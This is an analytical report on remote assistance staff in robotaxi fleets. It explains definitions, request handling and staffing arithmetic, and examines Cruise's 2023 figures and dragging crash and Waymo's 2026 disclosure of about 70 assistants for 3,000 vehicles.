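# Remote Assistance in Robotaxi Fleets: Staffing, Requests for Help and What Companies Report

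## What remote assistance is and how it is counted

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and track other traffic for the whole ride without a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in February 2026 that its cars were giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American cities. Amazon's Zoox, Tesla and several Chinese companies also run fleets. These companies employ people in offices, sometimes on another continent, who respond when a car encounters a situation its software cannot resolve with confidence.

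A robotaxi fleet's economics depend a good deal on how many remote assistants it needs. Replacing each taxi driver with a remote assistant saves no labor, while having one assistant for every hundred cars would save nearly all of the driving labor. Public figures are hard to compare, mostly because people use the same words for different jobs and events.

### Advice and control

The usual definitions come from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International also sets out the levels of driving automation (SAE, 2021). Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The assistant may give the vehicle a new goal or even a new path, as long as the system does all the driving. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle performs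 some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration, and has the authority to overrule the system. Choosing destinations and departure times is dispatch, a separate function even when the same person does both. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently.

Either kind of help can get a robotaxi past the same obstacle. In an interview about the revision, SAE (2021) gave the example of a double-parked vehicle that a robotaxi can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. Someone in the operations center could drive the robotaxi past the vehicle remotely, or give the system guidance and let it do the driving.

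The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program under SAE, built on these definitions in a best practice. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle, and calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers." Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, led the work on the consortium's definitions because it wanted guidance that distinguished remote assistance from remote control.

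The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear in practice than on paper. Senator Edward Markey (2026), who wrote to the companies to ask about their remote staff, remarked that giving a vehicle specific directives can be hard to distinguish from operating it. Tesla told him that its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 mph, which is remote driving under any definition. Waymo told him that it has never used remote driving, but the same letter described a tool that would let an assistant prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo had used the tool only in training, but it is at least close to remote driving. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman finds the split between "assistant" and "driver" too simple and proposes six human roles, including supervisor,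 decision-maker and responder.

Experts disagree about whether remote assistance affects safety. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that under the best practice the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation, so frequent requests for help would be a concern for economies of scale, not safety. He worried instead about a car that is confused but doesn't ask for help. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, a study from the research organization MITRE, recommend that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until enough evidence shows that it introduces no safety risks. Whether assistance affects safety depends mainly on whether the vehicle can detect a bad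 answer. It can refuse a path with a cyclist in it, but if it asked for help because it could not tell whether a lane was closed, it has less to check the answer against. For that kind of request, MITRE's caution seems the better default.

### The life of a request

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and its software sends a request for someone to confirm which lane they close. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system sends requests when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without it. This is hard to square with SAE's definition, which refers to situations the system cannot manage. It also means that the number of requests does not directly measure how often the software fails. Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a process in which the request comes later. Its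 vehicle first makes a safe maneuver, such as a controlled stop, then requests assistance and attaches its own plan for a person to approve or replace.

The request now joins a queue. Rudin and colleagues distinguish centers that allocate work by assignment from those that use a queue, and Waymo and Tesla both described something like a queue. Waymo's software sends each request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Between requests, the assistant doesn't monitor any particular car.

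The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. The assistant then picks an answer and sends it. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". It reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, so most of that time is presumably spent finding a free assistant and waiting for that person to look and decide.

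While it waits for an answer, the car keeps driving or keeps checking whether it can. When the answer arrives, the system checks it against current sensor data, then acts on it, delays it or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then set off once the road was clear. The assistant returns to the pool after replying. Waymo wrote that in a "vast majority" of cases, the system resolves its own question before an assistant replies.

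If a request goes unanswered, a car that can proceed without help drives on. For cars that do need help, the companies describe much the same fallback, a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state such as being parked at the curb. An Aurora truck would pull off the freeway. Zoox and Nuro wrote that their vehicles can bring themselves to a safe state without a connection, and Motional sends a field crew when nobody can solve the problem remotely. But SAE's account of the minimal risk condition allows a vehicle to stop in its own lane, so a car can reach that condition and still block the street. Some requests also hold a car in place. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's utilities commission that a car seeking confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant has dealt with the request. This is usually quick, but during a San Francisco power cut in December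 2025 it took longer, and some cars were left standing at intersections.

Requests vary considerably in difficulty. The simplest on Waymo's list is an occupancy check, in which the assistant looks to see whether the cabin is empty. Confirming a road or lane closure is harder because the assistant has to work out what cones, signs or perhaps a waving worker mean for traffic. Proposing a path around an obstacle is harder still, since it requires some judgment of space and of what other road users may do next. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for such tasks and tracks their handling time, the working time an assistant spends on one answered request, but its letter to Markey gives no figures for handling time.

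### Four counts that people mix up

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 100 robotaxis sends 1,000 requests in one hour. The cars resolve 700 of these before anyone replies, and remote assistants answer the other 300. In 240 of those answers, the assistant reports that the cabin is empty or confirms what the car already planned to do. The other 60 change the driving plan. The company could truthfully report 10 requests per car per hour if it counts every request, 3 if it counts only those answered, or 0.6 if it counts only those that changed the driving plan.

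A company could report no disengagements even if its cars received remote help all day. In California's reports, a disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode during testing for one of the reasons listed in the state's rule, and a car stays in autonomous mode when a remote assistant gives it advice.

Markey's letter asked each company how often assistance sessions occurred and, separately, in what share of them human input altered the driving plan. In a footnote, however, he compared a former Waymo worker's statement to Reuters that they intervened about 30 times a day with the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for more than 600,000 miles in 2020, and called the discrepancy unexplained. If the worker was answering requests for help, there may be no discrepancy, because the two figures count different events. But the worker reportedly used the word "disengage", so we can't tell from the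 footnote alone.

Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 percent now. The drop suggests the software has become better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show whether total interactions per mile fell, because a share can shrink even if the total rises. California's utilities commission has added another measure, the "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo has objected that only an expert reviewing each stop could determine whether the help was necessary.

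### From requests to staff

Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to set a staffing ratio: from the bottom up, by assessing workload, or from the top down, by looking at how the whole system performs. The bottom-up method comes down to one line of arithmetic:

assistants needed = answered requests per hour × handling time in hours ÷ occupancy

Occupancy is the share of an assistant's time on duty spent handling requests. If assistants answer 300 requests an hour from the invented fleet, each request takes one minute, and the company wants its assistants busy half the time, it needs 300 × 1/60 ÷ 0.5 = 10 assistants.

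| Case | Answered requests per hour | Handling time | Occupancy | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 60 seconds | 50% | 10 |
| Half the request rate | 150 | 60 seconds | 50% | 5 |
| Half the handling time | 300 | 30 seconds | 50% | 5 |

Halving the number of requests saves as much labor as halving the average handling time, because the formula multiplies the two. A company can cut its staff with better driving software or with better screens and shorter questions, and an outsider who sees only the staff numbers cannot tell how it did so. But if better software removes the easy questions first, the remaining ones are harder and the average handling time goes up, so halving the requests would save less than half the labor.

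Putting all 1,000 requests into the formula, instead of only the answered ones, would overestimate the number of assistants the fleet needs, giving 33. Counting only answered requests slightly underestimates the work, because it leaves out cases where an assistant opens a request and studies the scene for, say, ten seconds before the car resolves the matter itself.

Occupancy has to stay well below 100 percent because requests do not arrive at even intervals. The Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing, estimates the resulting waits. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that handling times vary widely around their average, and that no car withdraws a request. With ten assistants in the invented fleet, about 4 percent of requests would have to wait, and the average wait over all requests would be under half a second. Six assistants could handle the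 same load at 83 percent occupancy, but about 59 percent of requests would then have to wait, and the average wait would rise to some 35 seconds, a long time for a car standing in a lane. Waits are far longer when one cause leads many cars to request help at once, which the formula does not account for.

Waymo breaks down its remote assistance request rates by city and time of day to plan staffing. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are. When they are too busy, it calls in more assistants, moves sessions to another center or takes robotaxis out of service.

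The formula gives the number of remote assistants working at a given moment. The on-duty ratio is the number of vehicles in the fleet divided by that number. If the 100 cars on the road are the whole fleet and ten assistants are on duty, the ratio is ten to one. The headcount ratio, which divides the fleet by the number of assistants employed across all shifts, is much lower because someone has to fill each seat on nights and weekends too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four and three days a week, which averages 42 hours. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes four people, not counting cover for illness and holidays. Ten seats take 40 people, which gives the same fleet 2.5 vehicles per employee.

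So a ratio means little unless we know which of the two it is and which jobs it includes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles. The 70 are people on duty, including the specialists who deal with collisions. The 3,000 is the whole fleet, including parked and charging cars, although only cars in use create work for the assistants.

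## Cruise in 2023: a request every few miles

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, competed with Waymo in San Francisco for a time. Its figures on remote help came out in November 2023, shortly after it lost its permit to run driverless cars in California. Some came from a newspaper's sources and some from Cruise's replies to the newspaper. In much of the argument that followed, people treated a count of requests, a share of driving time and two different staffing ratios as if they measured the same thing.

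### The collision of October 2

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from investigators' reports. The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond by pulling over and reaching a minimal risk condition, so the car started moving again a twentieth of a second later and reached 7.7 mph. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

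Cruise's cars sent requests every few miles, but in the worst accident in the company's history, the car moved off without waiting for an answer. An assistant who connected at the five-second mark had less than four seconds to make sense of the video and react. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from the remote center before it moved again. The crash came close to the case he worries about, in which a confused car doesn't ask for help.

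It is still unclear what the assistants saw. Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, records two recollections from Cruise's own early interviews. One assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bump, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but neither recollection mentions a person under the moving car. Cruise had laid off both assistants by the time Quinn Emanuel tried to reach them, and neither gave the firm an interview. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the firm said it did not consider the missed interviews essential. That may be right for an investigation of what Cruise told regulators, but the two assistants were probably the best witnesses available on what remote staff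 can make out in a crash.

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer used the remote assistance data to work out that the car had moved after the impact. His message is the first known mention of the dragging inside Cruise. Later that day, according to an official's declaration in a CPUC (2023) filing, a Cruise employee told the utilities commission that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. He didn't mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian 20 feet in between, which made remote assistance sound like a safeguard that had worked. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then took its cars off the road in every city.

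### What the Times reported and what Cruise answered

On November 3, The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the operation, that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Michigan Public (2023) wrote at year's end that remote workers had to intervene "to control" the cars, which sounds like remote driving. Cruise maintained that its assistants never steered. According to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, the company told CNBC that they supplied only "wayfinding intel."

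Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Gizmodo noted that he largely confirmed the story. He wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time on average in complex urban environments. He said the Times figure counted how often cars asked for help, and that the cars resolved many of those requests themselves before a person looked. Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

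| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | The New York Times | Operations staff in all jobs |
| Every 2.5 to 5 miles | The New York Times | Interventions, or requests according to Vogt |
| Every 4 to 5 miles | Cruise, to CNBC | Remote assistance sessions |
| 2 to 4% of the time | Vogt | Time in which a car receives remote assistance |
| One per 15 to 20 vehicles | Cruise, to CNBC | Remote assistants only |

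Cruise had given a lower figure a year earlier. GM Authority's *Remote Human Supervision May Be Required For Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reported that the company relied on humans for less than one percent of driving time. The software is unlikely to have got that much worse in a year. Cruise expanded quickly in 2023, so its cars may have driven on harder streets. The company may instead have measured something different, as neither figure came with a definition.

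### Whether the figures fit together

The following calculations are this report's own, not Cruise's or the Times's, and they depend on assumptions that Cruise never confirmed. If each car needs help 2 percent of the time, 15 cars together need 0.30 hours of assistance per hour of driving. At 4 percent, 20 cars need 0.80 hours. One assistant for 15 to 20 cars would therefore be busy between 30 and 80 percent of the time. That range is believable for a control room, so Vogt's percentage and Cruise's ratio are at least compatible.

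Cruise's ratio of one remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars must count only assistants on duty, not everyone employed in the role. Mathews (2024), *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, reports that remote assistants in Scottsdale, Arizona, worked ten hours a day, four days a week, in a room that ran around the clock. At 40 hours a week each, it takes 4.2 people to keep one position staffed at all times. If the ratio counted all employed assistants, each person on duty would have covered 63 to 84 cars and would have had to be busy at least 126 percent of the time.

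At the top of the range, there isn't much spare capacity. Brooks, a roboticist and a frequent Cruise passenger, puts the fleet at 300 cars for part of 2023. With 20 cars per assistant, that means 15 people on duty. At 4 percent assistance, 12 of them would be busy on average, leaving three free for anything unusual. By the Erlang C formula, about a third of requests would have to wait, but the average wait over all requests would be only about six seconds if each took a minute to handle, which is tolerable on an ordinary evening.

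The rate per mile also fits, assuming a robotaxi averages 12 mph in city traffic. A car that requests help every four to five miles would then do so every 20 to 25 minutes, or two or three times an hour. If it receives assistance for 2 to 4 percent of the time, each request takes 24 to 60 seconds. At the Times' most frequent rate, one request every 2.5 miles, each would take 15 to 30 seconds. Both ranges are plausible for a mixture of quick confirmations and longer jobs of guiding a car around an obstacle.

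The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is compatible with one assistant per 15 to 20 vehicles because it covers a much wider staff. The Scottsdale office also housed customer service, incident management and roadside dispatch, and other contractors went out to cars on the street. On one of Brooks' rides, for example, a voice in the car asked whether he was having trouble with the unlock button in his app, which is customer support and not help with driving.

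If the figure of 1.5 operations staff per car is a headcount, remote assistants would have made up roughly 14 to 19 percent of that staff. At 4.2 people per seat, keeping one assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars requires employing 0.21 to 0.28 assistants per car. The estimate is rough, partly because the assistants had other duties that this ratio doesn't account for. Mathews reports that they also watched the test cars that had people at the wheel, and alerted a supervisor if a driver blinked too slowly or let go of the steering wheel.

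Cruise never disclosed the rate of answered requests or the share of answers that changed what the car did, two numbers that would have settled most of the dispute. The "many" requests resolved before a person looked could have been 30 percent of the total or 90 percent. At three requests per car per hour, a person would have replied about twice an hour in the first case and about once every three hours in the second. Cruise's disengagement reports to California count a different event, so they don't supply either number. If the rate of answered requests had been far lower than one every few miles, publishing it would have been an obvious reply to the Times. Vogt's decision not to is only weak evidence of a higher rate, because Cruise had many other problems that week.

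### Was it too much help?

Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, wrote after almost 40 rides in Cruise cars that they "were not even autonomous," because human operators intervened in almost 5 percent of rides. He seems to have mistaken Vogt's figure, a share of time, for a share of rides. If requests came at random, on average every four to five miles, about half of three-mile rides would include at least one. The 5 percent figure therefore greatly understates the share of rides with a request for help. Requests this frequent don't mean that the cars weren't driving themselves, since the operators gave only advice, and with one request every 20 minutes, the cars drove most of the time without any.

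Gary Marcus, a longtime skeptic of driverless cars, wrote in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that no commercial product could make a profit if it needed remote operators anything like that often. He cautioned that nobody yet knew what the numbers referred to, and that the interventions might be minor things from a company being very careful. Many people who passed on the figures left out this caveat. But Marcus changed the Times' 1.5 operations workers per vehicle to 1.5 "external operators", although he had quoted the original wording a few paragraphs earlier.

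Going by Cruise's ratio, Marcus was wrong about the requests. An assistant who covers 15 to 20 cars works 93 to 95 percent fewer hours than taxi drivers would have worked in them. Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* also concluded that asking for help a few times an hour does not hurt commercial viability.

His doubts about profit look better founded if they are based on the whole operations staff. At 40 hours a week, 1.5 workers supply 60 hours of labor per car. A conventional taxi on the road for 100 hours a week needs 100 hours of driving, so Cruise would have saved 40 percent of the labor but would still have had to pay for the sensors and computers. If the Times meant 1.5 workers per car on duty at any one time, Cruise used more labor than the taxis it hoped to replace. DSHR's Blog's *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) called the economics "the really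 devastating part of the article," and that seems right for Cruise in 2023. But a young service employs many people whose numbers need not grow with the fleet, so Cruise's staffing that year is weaker evidence of what robotaxis must cost in the long run.

Vogt argued that assistance was already low enough that there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further." At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, one assistant per 15 to 20 cars costs $1.50 to $2.00 per car per hour. Halving the number of requests would save at most a dollar per car per hour. If everyone in operations cost the same, that reduction would cut the operations payroll by 7 to 9 percent. Vogt's argument therefore holds up on wages, because Cruise had better places to look for savings.

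Besides adding to Cruise's payroll, requests for help could delay other drivers. San Francisco complained repeatedly that driverless Cruise cars sat disabled and blocked traffic, and a car waiting for an answer in a live lane holds up everyone behind it. Fewer requests would also have left more assistants free when many cars needed help at once. The wage savings, which look trivial for 300 cars, would have grown with the fleet. Cruise was planning for $1 billion in revenue by 2025. With 1,000 cars on the road, it would have employed 210 to 280 assistants at the 2023 ratio, and halving the requests would have let it do without half of them.

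Vogt did not want to eliminate remote staff entirely. When asked in 2022 whether Cruise could ever take humans out of the loop, he replied "Why?" and said customers had peace of mind knowing a person was there to help. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, thought the disclosure should never have been a scandal, because other companies also use remote staff and have good reason to. He disagreed with Cruise about what to call them, since he considers them drivers in a practical sense.

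### The end of the service

Once the cars were off the road, managers had the remote assistants review and label thousands of video clips instead. One assistant who was on duty on October 2 told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked about that night. That assistant lost the job in November. In December Cruise cut 900 of its 3,800 employees. It had also ended work for some of the contingent workers who supported driverless operations, according to Lincoln Daily News' *GM's struggling Cruise business to cut one-quarter of its workforce*.

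In May 2024 Cruise announced that it would resume testing in Phoenix with safety drivers. But GM had already cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion, and in December 2024 it shut the robotaxi business down. Wolf Street's *GM Shuts Down its Misbegotten Robotaxi Money-Pit after Acquiring Cruise in 2016* (2024) puts GM's total spending on the business at $10 billion. Cruise's request rate and staffing ratios describe a system that no longer operates, so they can't be used as figures for fleets running today.

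## Waymo: about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo kept its remote staffing figures confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. On February 17, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, disclosed the number of assistants on duty in a letter to Senator Markey, whose office says he had sent 14 questions to seven companies. Cruise's figures had come out piecemeal during a dispute with a newspaper, whereas Waymo's appear in a signed letter from a company that still runs a large fleet. The letter contains enough numbers to estimate how much help the staff could give, but Waymo declined to disclose how often its cars request help.

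### How the pool works

The 70 assistants on duty wait in a common pool, and none of them watches a particular car, although Understanding AI wrote that they "oversee" the fleet. When assistants log out for a break, they leave the pool immediately, and the software passes their tasks to someone else.

Training for Waymo's separate certificates includes lectures on the driving system, watching experienced assistants, simulations that replay recorded events, and supervised work with the live tools. Assistants' accounts give them access only to the tools they are certified to use. Applicants also take tests of color vision and spatial recognition, which makes sense because the job involves interpreting traffic scenes and suggesting paths around obstacles.

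All assistants must recertify every six months. Waymo also measures whether their answers are correct, and an assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. This strict rule works only for mistakes that somebody notices. Waymo logs every interaction, and team leads use a sample of these interactions to coach assistants. The company published no error rate, so we can't tell how often assistants give wrong answers.

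Waymo reserves its most complex work for the Event Response Team, its most senior assistants, who all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and the police, arrange towing and collect data for reports to regulators. They are also the only assistants who could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

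Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds. Its cars are supposed to pull over after a collision even if no one has confirmed it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 did so while pulling over in this way. Waymo's cars may well be able to detect a person underneath before they move, but McNamara didn't describe such a capability in the letter.

The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half are in the United States, including the whole Event Response Team. Outside vendors help run the Philippine operation under Waymo's supervision. If one center has an outage, the software reassigns its work to another.

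### Network delays and the 2 mph tool

The American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same median one-way delay, about 150 milliseconds. Waymo cited this as evidence that the route through the network affects delay much more than physical distance does.

The median delay for the centers abroad is 250 milliseconds. A car traveling at 25 mph covers about 9 feet in that time, so an assistant in the Philippines sees the street as it was a moment earlier. A remote driver with that delay might brake too late. For an assistant giving advice, the time needed to look and decide matters far more than the delay. If that took five seconds, the car would travel about 180 feet, and its software would have to check the answer against a changed scene even if the assistant were nearby. On this point, Waymo argues convincingly that distance is not the main problem.

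Markey had also asked for the worst-case delay at each center, which Waymo did not provide. A median gives little information about bad connections, since half of all transmissions take longer. Waymo wrote that it monitors connections, that assistants escalate serious delays, and that a car without a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over.

Delay matters more for Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane on a fast road. The tool moves the car at 2 mph, and only specially trained members of the Event Response Team could use it. At that speed, a car travels about 5 inches during a 150-millisecond delay, so a late command would do little harm to the maneuver itself. But a 60-foot move would take about 20 seconds, with traffic passing at full speed.

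As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training, and it may now need the tool less often. In November, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

### What Waymo withheld

When Markey asked how often its cars request help, Waymo called the raw number "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. Its reasons were that better software keeps reducing requests per mile and that cars resolve most requests before an assistant answers.

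Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, since its cars also send them when they could proceed without help. But Markey had also asked about the answers that changed a car's plan, which would be much more informative. The raw number also matters for judging whether Waymo has enough assistants, because the company uses it to plan staffing.

Waymo also claimed confidentiality for its incident logs, operating manuals, system boundaries and operator-to-vehicle ratios, arguing that they could reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. Yet the letter and a Waymo blog post both gave figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The information Waymo withheld may be the rule it uses to plan staffing, such as a minimum number of assistants for each city and hour. Such a rule would show more clearly than the average how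 the company handles a busy evening.

Outsiders cannot directly check either claim behind "not material." Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen "materially" but gave no rate for any year. In the same letter, it described the share of requests that the cars resolve themselves as both "most of the time" and "a vast majority." If "most" means 51 percent, assistants answer 49 of every 100 requests, nearly ten times as many as the five they would answer if "a vast majority" means 95 percent.

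### What the staffing figures imply

The calculations below are this report's own and use Waymo's rounded figures of 70 assistants, 3,000 vehicles, 4 million miles a week and 400,000 trips a week. Waymo has not confirmed any of the results.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On-duty ratio | 3,000 ÷ 70 | About 43 vehicles per assistant |
| Assistant-hours per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
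| Miles per assistant-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | About 340 |
| Assistant time per trip | 11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 | About 1.8 minutes |
| Least headcount on 40-hour weeks | 11,760 ÷ 40 | 294 people |
| Headcount ratio | 3,000 ÷ 294 | About 10 vehicles per assistant employed |

Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* put the ratio of on-duty assistants to vehicles at roughly one to 41, but the correct figure is about one to 43. Both ratios include parked cars. If Waymo's cars average 12 mph while driving, the speed assumed earlier for Cruise, then 4 million miles a week means that about 2,000 cars are moving at any given time, on average. That is about 28 moving cars per assistant, a better figure to compare with Cruise's 15 to 20 driverless cars per assistant.

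Comparing miles driven per hour of an assistant's work avoids having to know how many Waymo cars are parked. At 12 mph, Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per assistant would have driven 180 to 240 miles in that hour. Waymo's 340 miles is 40 to 90 percent more. The real gap may be larger, though still well short of tenfold, because Waymo's 70 assistants include the Event Response Team, and Cruise's ratio may have left out the staff who managed incidents.

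The 1.8 minutes per trip cover all the time assistants spend on duty, including waiting for requests and helping cars on their way to a pickup. Each trip accounts for about 10 miles of driving, some of it without a passenger. At 12 mph, that takes 50 minutes, so Waymo's assistants work about 3.5 percent of the hours that taxi drivers would need for the same driving. By this measure, remote assistance is not a serious obstacle to the economics of Waymo's service.

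The headcount of 294 is a minimum. Waymo's example schedule covers a day with three nine-hour shifts that overlap by an hour at each change, so covering one post for a week takes 21 shifts. If each person works five shifts a week, the post needs 4.2 people, the same as with a 40-hour week. If holidays, illness and retraining took up 15 percent of staff time, the headcount would rise to about 346, or fewer than nine vehicles per assistant.

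Waymo has not disclosed a total for support staff per vehicle comparable to the 1.5 operations workers per vehicle that The New York Times reported for Cruise. Waymo wrote that mechanics, cleaners, security guards and drivers who test the technology also support its fleet, and that remote assistants are a relatively small part of this workforce. In a filing to California's utilities commission, the company described a separate Rider Support team that contacts passengers after a trip interruption.

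### How much help could 70 people give?

Seventy people could not drive 2,000 cars at once, so Waymo's fleet can't be remote-controlled. But the staffing figures don't show that requests for help are rare, because an assistant who needs only half a minute for each request can answer many. The figures therefore don't support a comment on the website Human Progress (2026), which argued that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the system must handle the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input.

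If each answer takes 30 seconds and assistants spend half their time handling requests, each assistant answers 60 requests an hour. The fleet drives 340 miles for every hour an assistant works, so the staff could answer one request every 5.7 miles, or nearly two per trip. That capacity is close to the rate Cruise reported, which was one session every four to five miles.

Waymo disclosed neither the handling time nor the occupancy, so both assumptions could be far off. The table below gives the miles driven per answered request for other values. A lower number means the staff could answer requests more often.

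| Handling time per request | 30% occupancy | 50% occupancy | 80% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4.7 miles | 2.8 miles | 1.8 miles |
| 30 seconds | 9.4 miles | 5.7 miles | 3.5 miles |
| 60 seconds | 18.9 miles | 11.3 miles | 7.1 miles |
| 120 seconds | 37.8 miles | 22.7 miles | 14.2 miles |

The same 70 people could thus handle anywhere from one request every 2 miles to one every 38. Waymo says that its average response takes "a matter of seconds" and that interactions are short, so the upper rows are more plausible for ordinary requests. Cabin checks could take less than 15 seconds. A collision would presumably occupy a member of the Event Response Team for much longer than two minutes.

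Waymo could, in principle, keep its assistants busier than a small company could, because random variation in requests causes much less waiting when the pool of assistants is large. In the earlier example, six assistants who were 83 percent busy kept cars waiting for about 35 seconds on average. By the Erlang C formula, 70 assistants at 80 percent occupancy would make only about 5 percent of requests wait. With a handling time of 30 seconds, the average wait over all requests would be about a tenth of a second.

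In practice Waymo has less spare capacity than that. The formula treats the 70 assistants as interchangeable, but one certified only for cabin checks can't suggest a path around a truck. If 20 of the 70 were dealing with collisions and other field events, the remaining 50 could answer one request every 7.9 miles under the original assumptions. Demand also varies over the day. If the fleet drives 50 percent more miles in its busiest hour than in an average hour and the number of assistants stays the same, assistants who are busy 50 percent of the time on average will be busy 75 percent of the time in that hour.

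The table also leaves out requests that nobody answers. If cars resolve 80 percent of requests before a person replies, one answered request every 5.7 miles would mean one request sent every 1.1 miles.

These figures are all upper limits on how much help the cars receive. Waymo's cars may need far less, and a careful company would keep spare assistants for emergencies. A ratio of 43 vehicles to one assistant could fit a fleet that rarely needs help or one that needs a quick answer on almost every trip.

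### A partial check from California

California data offer some evidence on which is closer to the truth. In November 2024, the state's Public Utilities Commission began requiring robotaxi companies to report cases in which their cars get stuck (CPUC, 2024). The public versions of the companies' quarterly reports are "highly redacted" because of confidentiality claims (Abdelhalim, 2026, *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*). Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its data on these stops, but some totals are public.

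*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four per 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one about every 200 miles. This rate is far below the one request every 5.7 miles that the staff could answer.

The two rates measure different things, though. Hubbard describes the stops as cases in which Waymo's remote team helps a car. If they match the commission's definition of a stoppage event, each lasted at least two minutes, so the total covers the more troublesome cases and leaves out any request that an assistant answered quickly or while the car kept moving.

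By a rough calculation, these stops are probably a small part of the job. If Waymo's cars everywhere stopped at the California rate, they would make 19,600 stops a week over 4 million miles. If each stop took two minutes of an assistant's time, the stops would fill about 6 percent of the 11,760 hours worked. At five minutes each, they would fill 14 percent. Unless assistants spend most of their time waiting, they must be doing a good deal of work that doesn't involve these stops. They therefore probably answer requests much more often than once every 200 miles, although nobody outside Waymo can say how much more often.

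The California figures also offer a limited test of Waymo's claim that requests grow more slowly than miles. Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the state in the third quarter than in the second, and remote assistance stops grew about as fast, so the rate per mile stayed the same. Two quarters are too few to contradict a claim about several years, and requests that don't involve a stop may have become rarer. The mix of roads also changed, because Waymo returned to freeways partway through the third quarter after a pause of more than two months.

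Passenger numbers are a poor guide to the assistants' workload. In California, rides fell 3 percent in the quarter while mileage rose, and cars drove 47.9 percent of the miles without a rider. Hubbard concludes that remote help grows with miles driven, so Waymo's assistants probably spend a substantial part of their time on empty cars.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

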